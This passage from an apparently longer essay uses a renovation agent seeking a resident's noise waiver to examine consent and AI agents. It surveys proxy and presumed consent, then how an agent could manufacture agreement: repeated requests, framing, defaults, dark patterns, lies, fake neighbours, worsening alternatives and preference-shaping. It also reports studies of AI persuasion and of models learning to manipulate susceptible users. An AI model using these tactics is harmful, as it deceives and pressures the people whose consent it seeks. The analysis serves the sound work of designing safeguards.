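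Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that work on aligning AI with human values has concentrated on a model's provider and its user. They want agents to disclose whom they work for and to be loyal to that person, except where loyalty would break the law. Disclosure would help Ana, but loyalty to the owner gives the agent another reason to prefer F1. A harm limit has to restrict a loyal agent as the law does, so that the owner cannot authorise the agent to exceed it.

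### Agreement inferred from conduct or silence

MacLean (1982) argued in *Risk and Consent* that consent is the most promising justification for central decisions that impose risks, but that nobody can get actual consent from everyone when a decision affects many people. He described three models of consent, each able to justify more than the last but also more controversial.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong draws on MacLean and others to distinguish explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. Explicit consent means saying yes. Implied consent is inferred from what people do or fail to do, and hypothetical consent is what they would agree to under stated conditions. Wong applies the distinction to deliberate changes to the climate, for which explicit consent would require answers from people who haven't been born.

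Suppose Ana chose a flat beside a busy railway. Her choice doesn't show that she has accepted noise in general. It may have been the only flat she could afford, and she may accept the noise of trains but not of concrete breakers. David Hume made a similar argument in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

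Silence is sometimes real consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday, asks for objections and waits, the people who say nothing have agreed. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for treating silence this way. People must know that their consent is in question, how to object and when the time for objecting ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have terrible consequences for them.

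Systems of presumed consent often drop the first condition. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have recorded a decision not to. Someone who never heard of the change hasn't decided anything, so critics call the consent a fiction. A defender could reply that the organs save lives and that anyone who minds can opt out. That may be a good argument for taking organs without consent from people who did not object, but it doesn't show that they consented.

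A notice on the stairs saying that F2 will start on Monday unless residents object would create a similar fiction. Ana would lose her protection if she came home late and walked past without reading it. The agent could perhaps rely on her silence at a residents' meeting that met all of Simmons's conditions, but it would have to know that she was there and had followed the proposal, and asking her would be easier than establishing that.

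### What someone would have agreed to

An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. Many people think the doctor may go ahead because the patient would have consented if awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts from cases like this and sets out two objections to giving hypothetical consent any moral weight.

The first objection is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Similarly, a runner doesn't deserve a medal just because she would have won under other conditions. Enoch sums up the objection by saying that hypothetical consent "is no consent at all".

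The second objection is that imagined consent does not justify the transfusion. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed to it, and she would have agreed because she wants to live and cares about her family and her projects. If "because" carries over from one step to the next, her wish to live and those concerns make the transfusion permissible. Her imagined consent is then at most useful evidence of what she cares about.

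Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter despite these objections. He separates two concerns about autonomy. One is non-alienation, which roughly means that what happens to a person should fit her deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means she has the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can answer the first concern but not the second. If the unconscious patient is a Jehovah's Witness who has always rejected transfusions, her commitments count against giving her one, even though she can't refuse it now.

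Ana's harm limit gives her the final say about noise above 10 hours. If she refuses F2, the agent can't go ahead because of a proof that she would have welcomed it had she been better informed. The agent can use that proof only as a reason to explain the plan to her once more.

Hypothetical consent has more force when nobody can ask the person affected. Suppose Ana is at home under heavy sedation after an operation. She has heard 10 hours of drilling when a pipe bursts inside her wall, and two more hours of drilling to fix it would save her belongings. The agent should have the pipe repaired because the work is urgent and protects things she cares about. This would override her limit because of an emergency, not because she waived it, so the owner's savings shouldn't count in the decision. Once she can answer, the agent must ask her before doing anything more.

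### Representatives and emergency research

Chloe's mother, who has dementia, has moved in with her and has her own 10-hour limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a patient can't decide, medical rules pass authority to the patient's earlier written instructions or to a proxy. If Chloe is her mother's lawful proxy, she could accept 14 hours on her mother's behalf to get a lift that would let her mother go outside again.

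This is real authority, and it can raise the mother's limit, but Chloe has to use it according to her mother's wishes and interests. She would abuse it by accepting £20,000 for herself in return for her mother's extra hours. If Chloe stands to gain from the plan, the agent should look for a representative who doesn't.

Doctors in an emergency often have no time to find a proxy. Since 1996, a US Food and Drug Administration regulation (21 CFR 50.24) has allowed some trials to enrol patients without consent. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and be unable to consent in time. Taking part must offer them the prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, announce it publicly and try to reach a representative or relative of each patient within the time available.

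Community consultation can lead researchers to change a trial or an ethics committee to reject it. The regulation doesn't require the community to consent for the patients, and it is unclear how a public meeting could consent for people who can't yet be identified, such as those who will be in car crashes next month.

From 2003 to 2006, Northfield Laboratories used this exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. Ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or salt solution. In hospital, patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to 12 hours, even though donated blood was available there. People could opt out of the trial by wearing a special bracelet.

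The bracelet fails most of Simmons's conditions. To use it, people had to hear about the trial, take seriously the chance of a terrible injury, get a bracelet and keep it on. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in an open letter to ethics committees that the exception no longer applied once a patient reached hospital, because donated blood was a satisfactory treatment.

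The results, published in 2009, covered 714 patients. Within 30 days, 13.4 per cent of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The objection about consent would stand even if PolyHeme had saved lives. Crews on the street had no blood to give, but that reason for using an experimental substitute no longer applied once patients reached the hospital. The renovation agent's emergency authority should likewise end when the pipe stops leaking, even if the contractors want to do other drilling while the wall is open.

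### Gatekeepers and communities

Cluster-randomised trials assign whole villages, schools or hospitals, rather than individuals, to different treatments. They often need permission from a gatekeeper, such as a head teacher or a village leader. Under the Ottawa Statement, a set of ethical guidelines published in 2012, gatekeepers should not give proxy consent for individuals in their group. If a trial may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority over them, the researchers need the gatekeeper's permission as well as any individual consent the trial requires.

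The Ottawa Statement lets an ethics committee waive individual consent if the trial would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. The 10-hour limit already works similarly, since noise below it needs no individual consent. The residents' association could act as gatekeeper for shared matters, such as closing the courtyard for two months.

Indigenous peoples have a stronger collective claim, because many of them hold land together and governments have often taken it without asking. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples prohibits relocating them without their "free, prior and informed consent". For projects on their land, it requires states to consult them in good faith in order to obtain that consent. Lawyers disagree about whether this consultation requirement gives them a veto.

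A developer also has to find out who can speak for the community. In British Columbia, elected Wet'suwet'en councils signed agreements for the Coastal GasLink pipeline, while hereditary chiefs opposed its route across traditional Wet'suwet'en territory. Both groups had a claim to speak for the Wet'suwet'en. An agent that could choose which group to recognise would have a strong reason to choose the side that consented.

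Even a representative body may fail to protect individual members. Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara alpaca and llama farmer in Peru, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee after a government water project dried out her family's pasture. In 2009 the Committee decided in her favour. It said that such projects require the free, prior and informed consent of the community's members and must also be proportionate, so as not to endanger the survival of the community and its members. On that view, the community's consent would not have permitted unlimited harm to its members.

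### When a member refuses

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) contrasts personal consent with impersonal forms, such as the consent of a majority of someone's fellow citizens or of her ancestors. For example, 199 of the 200 residents might vote to hammer in the piles, which would give everyone 20 hours of noise, while Ana votes against it. Wong notes that the justification for group consent remains controversial.

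There is a reasonable case for binding a resident to a majority's decision to approve building work, even if she objects. The harm can't be limited to those who agree to it, so her veto would decide the matter for everyone. She also benefits from collective decisions she didn't choose, including the noise rules that protect her. And if the building's articles let a two-thirds majority approve such work and she accepted them when she moved in, she has personally consented to the procedure.

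That last argument depends on what Ana accepted. Rousseau pointed out in *The Social Contract* that majority voting rests on an agreement, and so presupposes that people were unanimous at least once. If Ana knowingly accepted articles that allow up to 20 hours of noise after a vote, they can bind her. Accepting articles that let the majority approve "improvements" doesn't show that she gave up her noise limit. If she had nowhere else to live, accepting even precise articles is weak evidence that she was willing.

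Without such an agreement, the vote can waive only rights that the residents hold together. If they share rights over the courtyard, a majority can release the contractors from a rule about closing it. The limit on harm to Ana protects her alone, so neither her neighbours nor the owner can waive it.

A city could still raise the general limit to 20 hours through its ordinary laws, which would reduce Ana's protection without her consent. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, considers how regulators can appeal to the consent of the governed when opinions are divided, and recognises that deciding what counts as consent is then a deep problem. It seems more honest to defend the new limit as an exercise of political authority than as something residents consented to. The city would have to justify it for everyone it affects, including people with migraines, and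 should set it before anyone knows which building will benefit. A vote held because one resident refused has neither safeguard and in effect just removes her limit.

### Predicting the answer

Relatives often make mistakes when they decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies and found that representatives predicted a patient's treatment choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. Smucker and colleagues had reported in 2000 that assuming the most common preference among elderly patients worked as well as asking the representatives those patients had chosen.

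Findings like these led Annette Rid and David Wendler to propose a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from the preferences of similar people. Critics object to basing a person's treatment on facts about a group. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own messages, writings and past medical decisions. They gave no accuracy figure because they left building and testing the system to others.

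The personalised model avoids the objection about groups, but even a correct prediction doesn't authorise anything, for the same reason that hypothetical consent doesn't. If the model predicts that Ana would accept 18 hours, she still hasn't had a chance to ask for quiet Saturdays, demand payment or reconsider. Defenders of the medical predictor can rightly reply that somebody has to decide for an unconscious patient, and that the alternative is a relative's guess. That reply doesn't apply to Ana, because someone can phone her and ask.

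High accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, as with the data permissions that Wu and colleagues predicted. A program that is wrong about only four of the 200 residents is useless if those four are the ones who would refuse the piles.

An agent can reasonably use predictions to give people more protection without asking them. If it predicts that a resident works nights, it can avoid drilling near her bedroom in the morning. At worst, a wrong prediction slows the work a little. But the agent needs her own consent to raise her harm limit, because a wrong prediction there could make her lose a day's sleep.

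### AI agents that accept on a person's behalf

Ana could also let her own AI agent answer for her. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that under European law an AI agent has no will of its own, so consent always comes from a person. An agent that accepts an offer generally binds its user only within the authority the user gave it. The European Union's new digital identity wallet could carry proof of that authority, such as a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 on behalf of a named person.

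Ana's mandate might let her agent accept up to 14 hours of noise, none of it on Saturdays, for at least £300 and until the end of April. If the agent accepts an offer within those terms, her limit rises to 14 hours, because Ana herself consented in advance. She must therefore understand the mandate as well as she would need to understand a direct request.

The mandate also has to be explicit. If Ana tells her agent to "deal with the builders", it might reasonably arrange a time for the electrician to call, but it shouldn't infer that it may accept noise on her behalf. It also shouldn't pass its authority on to other agents without her permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that consent without a defined scope can keep spreading and draw people into dealings with parties they never meant to authorise.

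The commercial law rule of apparent authority would be dangerous here. Riedl and Desai explain that a company can be bound by an employee who had no authority to sign a contract, if the company gave him a title and business card that suggested he did. The rule protects sellers who can't check every employee's instructions. In the flats, it would protect the renovation agent and leave Ana to endure the drilling if her agent malfunctioned and appeared to have her permission. Unlike a mistaken purchase, which a bank can often reverse, 14 hours of noise can't be undone. The renovation agent should rely only on authority that Ana really gave, and confirm it with her through a channel that her agent doesn't control.

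Ana's agent may also be working for somebody else. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user asked to pay less than $500 and may never learn of the cheaper offer. If the owner of the flats gave every resident a free AI representative, Ana's might accept £300 when she could have got £400, or never tell her that she could refuse.

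### An experiment with AI representatives

Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested how people feel about being represented in this way (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). They asked participants to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. For privacy, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

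After excluding 68 people who failed an attention check, the study had 746 American participants. Each went through three processes in random order:

- in direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people
- with an AI representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion
- with a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without a discussion, also using four mock interviews

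Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. By these ratings, the representatives closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap between the single AI and direct discussion, or about half. Anthis and colleagues report that the representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap, which matches a separate satisfaction questionnaire. The representatives closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

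Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and another felt they had "no agency in the discussion" after the short interview. People also changed their own views less when an agent spoke for them. Their preferred budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 when they took part directly.

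The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to see what gives a representative influence. They measured how close the group's final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted. If aₖ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority k and gₖ is the percentage in the final budget, the score is

100 − ½ Σ |aₖ − gₖ|.

Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and got 25 per cent for each priority would score 80. Agents got results closer to what their person wanted when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. Two residents with the same wishes could therefore get different results because one had a more influential model or had told it to cooperate less.

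In an earlier round of 1,000 discussions, the agents had to write a policy in ordinary language, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants such agents to enforce a limit. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed total forces trade-offs between people's priorities.

The human study measured satisfaction and perceived fairness, which are sensible measures for a consultation. No participant gave an agent authority to waive a right, and all of them faced simulated people instead of real neighbours. A compromise can also score well on closeness without being consent. If Ana wants no more than 10 hours of noise and the group settles on 12, the result is close to her wish but still breaks her limit. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the method to amplify human input rather than replace it.

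### Who can lift a limit

A designer can build these differences into the agent by restricting which kinds of evidence may change a person's limit while the agent is working.

| Substitute for a direct yes | Can it lift the person's limit? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or silence | Only if the person knew that silence meant yes and could easily object | Suggest whom to ask |
| Hypothetical consent | No | Guide emergency action for the person's benefit |
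| Lawful representative | Yes, if the person can't decide and the choice serves their wishes and interests | Object for them |
| Community or gatekeeper | No, unless the person agreed to be bound | Release rights the group holds and improve the plan |
| Prediction | No | Justify extra protection |
| Own AI agent with an explicit mandate | Yes, within the mandate | Negotiate terms |
| AI agents in a policy discussion | No | Help set general limits in advance |

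Only a lawful representative can lift a limit without an earlier choice by the person it protects, and only when that person can't choose. The nurse across the street can choose, but nobody has asked her. Until somebody does, the agent has to keep the noise that reaches her within the general limit, without knowing her name or when she sleeps. It could do this by attaching limits to nearby homes as well as to known residents, and by assuming that someone may be home in each one. The designers should set those limits lower than Ana's, because Ana at least knows whom to complain to.

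## How agreement can be manufactured

Ana's own consent is the best authority the agent can have for raising her limit, but the agent benefits from that consent and controls how it is requested. Manufactured consent is agreement that the agent gets by deceiving, pressuring or steering the person, or by arranging the circumstances to obtain it. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that tries many ways of asking and keeps whichever produces the most waivers can end up using methods its designers would never have approved.

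### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose Ana's feelings about F2 vary with the day she has had, and on any given evening there is a 20 per cent chance that she would agree to it. If the agent asks on up to five evenings and stops at the first yes, its chance of getting her waiver is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

Over ten evenings, the agent's chance of getting a yes is 89 per cent. Ana minds the noise as much as she did before, but the agent kept asking after each no and stopped at the first yes. If it had asked five times and gone by the majority of her answers, its chance would have been about 6 per cent.

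The agent needs fewer requests if it times them well. It may notice that tenants agree more readily in the last week of the month, when the rent is nearly due and £200 seems like more money. If it needs waivers from any 20 of the 200 residents, it can also look for the 20 who find it hardest to refuse, and nobody reading its messages would see anything wrong. A rule that a refusal stands until the plan changes would prevent repeated requests, and choosing the 20 residents at random would prevent the agent from targeting the most compliant.

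### Wording and defaults

The agent can truthfully tell Ana either that F2 means 18 hours of loud noise or that her flat will be free of it for nearly 99 per cent of March and April. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die.

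An agent can't avoid choosing some wording when it asks for a waiver, but it shouldn't choose the wording that gets the most waivers. Some people defend this kind of steering on the grounds that a doctor has to put the figure one way or the other. The Encyclopedia replies with the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The agent could give both figures, or use wording that somebody else has written.

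Default answers can have a very large effect on what people agree to. In 2003, two researchers at Columbia University published an experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and decided whether to be organ donors there. Of those who started as non-donors and could switch, 42 per cent chose to donate, compared with 82 per cent of those who started as donors and could switch, and 79 per cent of those who had no default and had to choose. Switching took one click, so effort explains little of the gap. The researchers suggest that people may take a default as a recommendation, or feel that they lose something by giving up their current status.

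They also compared European countries. Only 12 per cent of people in Germany had opted in, while in Austria, where people were donors unless they objected, 99.98 per cent counted as consenting, including everyone who had never thought about it. Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant services, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed the later evidence and also found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under presumed consent, though the default is only one of many influences.

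In the experiment, about as many people agreed to donate under the opt-out default as with no default. This suggests that the opt-in default held back willing people, not that the opt-out default tricked people into donating. Nobody knows how many residents would accept 18 hours of drilling if they had to choose without a default, so the agent should send Ana a form with neither answer selected.

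Making refusal slightly harder to find also gets more people to agree. One team of researchers examined cookie banners from the five most popular suppliers on 680 leading British websites and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal requirements based on European law. They then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Moving the opt-out button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. A renovation agent could easily do the same thing by offering Ana two buttons, "Agree" and "More options".

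### Interfaces that wear people down

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) describes dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them. The researchers tested some of these interfaces by offering people a plan to protect their data against identity theft. Participants thought they would be spending their own money. Nobody paid anything, and the researchers told everyone the truth afterwards, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

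Strahilevitz later presented the results to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022). In the control group, 11 per cent accepted the plan. Mild dark patterns raised this to 26 per cent and aggressive ones to 42 per cent. Counting everyone who gave up partway through as a refusal lowers the last two figures to 25 and 37 per cent.

The aggressive version made people angrier, but according to CBS News only those who refused the plan were angry. Those who enrolled were not noticeably annoyed, and many didn't realise they had bought anything. The owner of the flats therefore couldn't rely on complaints to find out whether his agent was manufacturing consent, because most would come from residents who had managed to say no.

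### Lies and pressure

An agent that wants Ana's waiver could falsely tell her that Slow is no longer available, or that Chloe has agreed to something Chloe actually refused. It could also pressure her without lying, for example by posting in the residents' group chat that the new lift will be ready five weeks earlier if she accepts F2. Her neighbours have some interest in knowing this, but the agent has also given them a reason to resent her if she refuses.

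An agent could also use false names to invent neighbours. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. In the flats, Ana might get messages from three invented residents saying they are tired of waiting for the lift.

### Making the alternative worse

Slow gives Ana 9 hours of noise. The agent could move all 9 to Saturday mornings, when she teaches the violin, without exceeding her limit or reducing the plan's value of 40. She may then prefer F2, which keeps her Saturdays free. The agent can describe both plans truthfully and give her a week to decide. She will have a good reason to agree to F2, but the agent will have created that reason by making Slow worse for her.

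The agent manufactured her agreement if it would have scheduled Slow differently had it not needed her consent. Nobody can tell that from the message she received. Preventing the problem is easier than detecting it, and can be done by having a person set the details of Slow before the agent knows whose waiver it will need.

### Changing what someone wants

The slowest method is to change what Ana wants. Over several months, the agent could chat with her every day, sympathise about the dust and speak warmly of the faster plan, until she really does want F2. People's wishes also change for good reasons, as when someone listens to the breaker for an hour and finds that it bothers her less than she feared. Both processes may produce the same wish, but they differ in whether she learned something about the noise or only grew fond of the agent.

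Training can produce such behaviour without anyone asking for it. In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to manipulate just those users and treat everyone else properly. In a block of 200 residents, that would be four people, and an inspector who read the agent's conversations with 20 residents chosen at random would miss all four about 65 per cent of the time.

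A milder form of the problem soon appeared outside simulations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users excessively, and said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By 2026 researchers were testing manipulation by language models on thousands of real people.

### What makes influence manipulative

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as people imagine. In a popular version of this account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum write that "manipulation is hidden influence", which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. That covers the preselected answer on a form but not nagging, because Ana knows exactly what the agent is doing when it sends its twelfth reminder.

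Widening the account to cover all non-rational influence would make it too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking would then be manipulative. Some manipulators also rely on their targets' reasoning. For example, a politician might put biblical references in his speeches so that religious voters will infer that he is like them.

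Another account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle, who defended an early version in 1996, said that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unfounded suspicions. An agent does it to Ana by making her feel far guiltier than a delayed lift warrants. The account doesn't easily cover someone who openly threatens to sulk unless he gets his way, because he may not have misled anyone.

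Trickery is also awkward to apply to software. On some versions of the account, the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty. An agent that sends guilt-inducing messages because they worked in the past may have no view about how guilty Ana ought to feel. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the trickery account "fails where it matters most". The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method of influence without regard for whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want. This closely fits an agent that selects messages by their success rate, and it doesn't require establishing what the agent believes.

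A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail but not purely misleading messages, which put no pressure on anybody, so most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation works this way.

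Several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. The Encyclopedia objects that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle recently answered that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition is possible and that cases only resemble one another to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can skip the definition, identify the feature of the influence that worries us and ask whether it is a problem. Her approach is enough for an agent's designers, who can forbid false claims and repeated requests without deciding what unites them.

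A ban on manipulation alone is not enough to prevent manufactured consent. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but distorts how she decides between them. By that standard, moving Slow's noise to Saturday mornings isn't manipulation, yet it still manufactures Ana's consent.

### When a manipulated yes still counts

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they disagree about which influences are manipulative. Slight steering alone should not cancel a waiver, because every request has to be worded somehow. A resident who likes the agent's polite tone, for example, can still consent.

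A better test is whether the influence removed something that valid consent requires. If the agent tells Ana that F2 is the only plan left, she doesn't know that a quieter one exists, and on Dougherty's account that alone makes her consent invalid. Her limit stays at 10 hours even if she would have accepted F2 anyway.

Now suppose she knows both plans and their hours, but the agent lies to her that Ben favours F2. If she doesn't care what Ben thinks, the lie had no effect and her consent is valid, for the same reason that a patient's consent is valid when he already knows the risk his doctor concealed. The agent has still wronged her by lying, so her consent is tainted but not void. If she agreed only to please Ben, the waiver should not count, because the agent got it by deceiving her about something that mattered to her.

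Framing is usually less serious. If the message includes both "18 hours" and "nearly 99 per cent quiet", Ana has the facts, and her waiver should stand even if the second phrase persuaded her. The agent should restate the plan plainly and give her a chance to change her mind. If the message left out the 18 hours, the waiver is void because she lacked that fact.

Pressure is harder to sort because it comes in degrees. Joel Feinberg put forms of influence on a spectrum from compulsion to simple requests, and thought the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act fell somewhere around manipulation and persuasion. One reasonable place to draw the line is where the agent makes refusing more unpleasant than it has a right to. Ana has to put up with reading and answering one message. But if she can only stop a month of reminders by saying yes, her yes should not raise her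 limit.

Even if F2 is better for Ana, as the agent might argue, that doesn't restore her consent. The Encyclopedia notes that manipulation can benefit its target and still be wrong, which is why people still debate well-meant nudges even when they agree that the nudges help.

Nobody can tell whether a particular person's yes depended on the manipulation. Of every 42 people who accepted Luguri and Strahilevitz's plan under the aggressive design, about 11 would presumably have accepted a plain offer, but nobody can tell them apart from the other 31. So if the owner of the flats discovers that his agent used such a design, he should treat all the waivers as void and have someone ask again without it. That takes a few days if the drilling hasn't started. Once it has, he can only compensate people, and he won't know which of them he wronged.

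### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading language models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

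The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were each paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. The AI systems' lead over professional canvassers was 5.9 points. Coaching sessions where the debaters could practise against the AI system reduced its lead but did not eliminate it.

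The AI systems were no longer more persuasive than the debaters when the researchers limited them to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, to match the debaters. Without those limits, they replied immediately with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's feeling that the persuader had made things up.

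This is a strong argument for limiting how much a renovation agent may write when it asks for a waiver. A hundred words are enough for the facts Ana needs. Thirty more claims about the benefits of finishing early would make her more likely to agree, and she probably wouldn't detect the false ones. She should be able to ask as many questions as she likes, but the agent should answer briefly and not add new arguments for F2.

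In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

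That is fairly reassuring for opinions but less so for waivers, because a person gives a waiver at a particular moment, as the participants did with their donations. If Ana agrees on Friday and the drilling starts on Monday, she may have had all 18 hours of it before the effect wears off. The obvious safeguard is to wait a few days after she agrees, then ask her to confirm without any further argument. The follow-up doesn't show how long to wait, since nobody measured opinions after a week.

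### Tests for manipulation

Much of what Hackenburg and colleagues measured may have been persuasion by ordinary argument rather than manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Working at Google DeepMind, they tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements.

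One group of participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. A third group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then used another language model to look for eight techniques in the conversations about policy, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency.

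At least one of these techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only a goal. The renovation agent resembles the second model because it has something to gain from Ana's agreement, but its designers never told it to make her feel guilty.

The instructions often made no difference to the outcome. In the policy task, both versions of the model changed people's minds more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success, while maligning other people was associated with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a filter for manipulative phrases would not be enough, because an agent could pass it and still get far more waivers than a neutral notice would.

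Akbulut and colleagues could not tell how much of that extra agreement was illegitimate. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because someone may change her mind after hearing a good argument from the same model that tried to frighten her. They also warn against relying on a test done in one setting to judge another, because results varied so much between topics and countries.

Telling Ana that she is dealing with software may not protect her, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Teaching people how such systems work looks more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 people play a language model going through its training, while 133 others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then faced an AI system that asked for a charitable donation, tried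 to get money out of them for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower for those who had played the model than for those who had watched the video.

The uncertainty range runs from a 4 per cent to a 65 per cent reduction, so the true benefit may be small. The tutorial also lowered the share of people who gave to charity, so it may have made some of them warier of requests they had no reason to refuse. It would also be unfair to make residents take a course before they can safely answer a message about drilling. The people who deploy the agent can better prevent the manipulation.

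### From purchases to waivers of harm

Nearly all of these experiments concern opinions, personal data or small sums of money. DeepMind's health task comes closest to a waiver of harm. People chose between a stronger supplement with more side effects and a milder one, and could give up part of their payment for a trial supply. The model was least effective in this task. It changed some people's stated preferences but had no significant effect on whether they gave up money or asked to see an adviser. However, the supplements were fictitious, and the side effects would have fallen on the person who hoped to benefit.

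People may well be harder to persuade when they face 18 hours of noise at home. They know their own flats and routines much better than they know national policy, and the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue. A £1 donation is also easy to agree to. But the persuaders in these experiments were strangers who had only one conversation with each person. Unless its designers prevent it, the renovation agent can do three things they couldn't: read a resident's calendar, come back the next evening after a refusal, and change what happens if the resident says no.

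In a closer test, researchers would pay volunteers to accept a mild but real nuisance, such as several hours of recorded drilling while they work. Half would be asked by an agent that scores points for each yes, and half by an agent that doesn't. The researchers could compare how many in each group agreed, check what each group thought it had agreed to, and ask everyone a week later whether they would make the same choice again.

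## Removing the agent's reason to influence consent

Without Ana's waiver, the renovation agent's best plan is worth 40 points. With it, the best plan is worth 70. Suppose a neutral question gets a yes from her with probability 0.4, and a question that presses her gets one with probability 0.7. The agent's expected value is then

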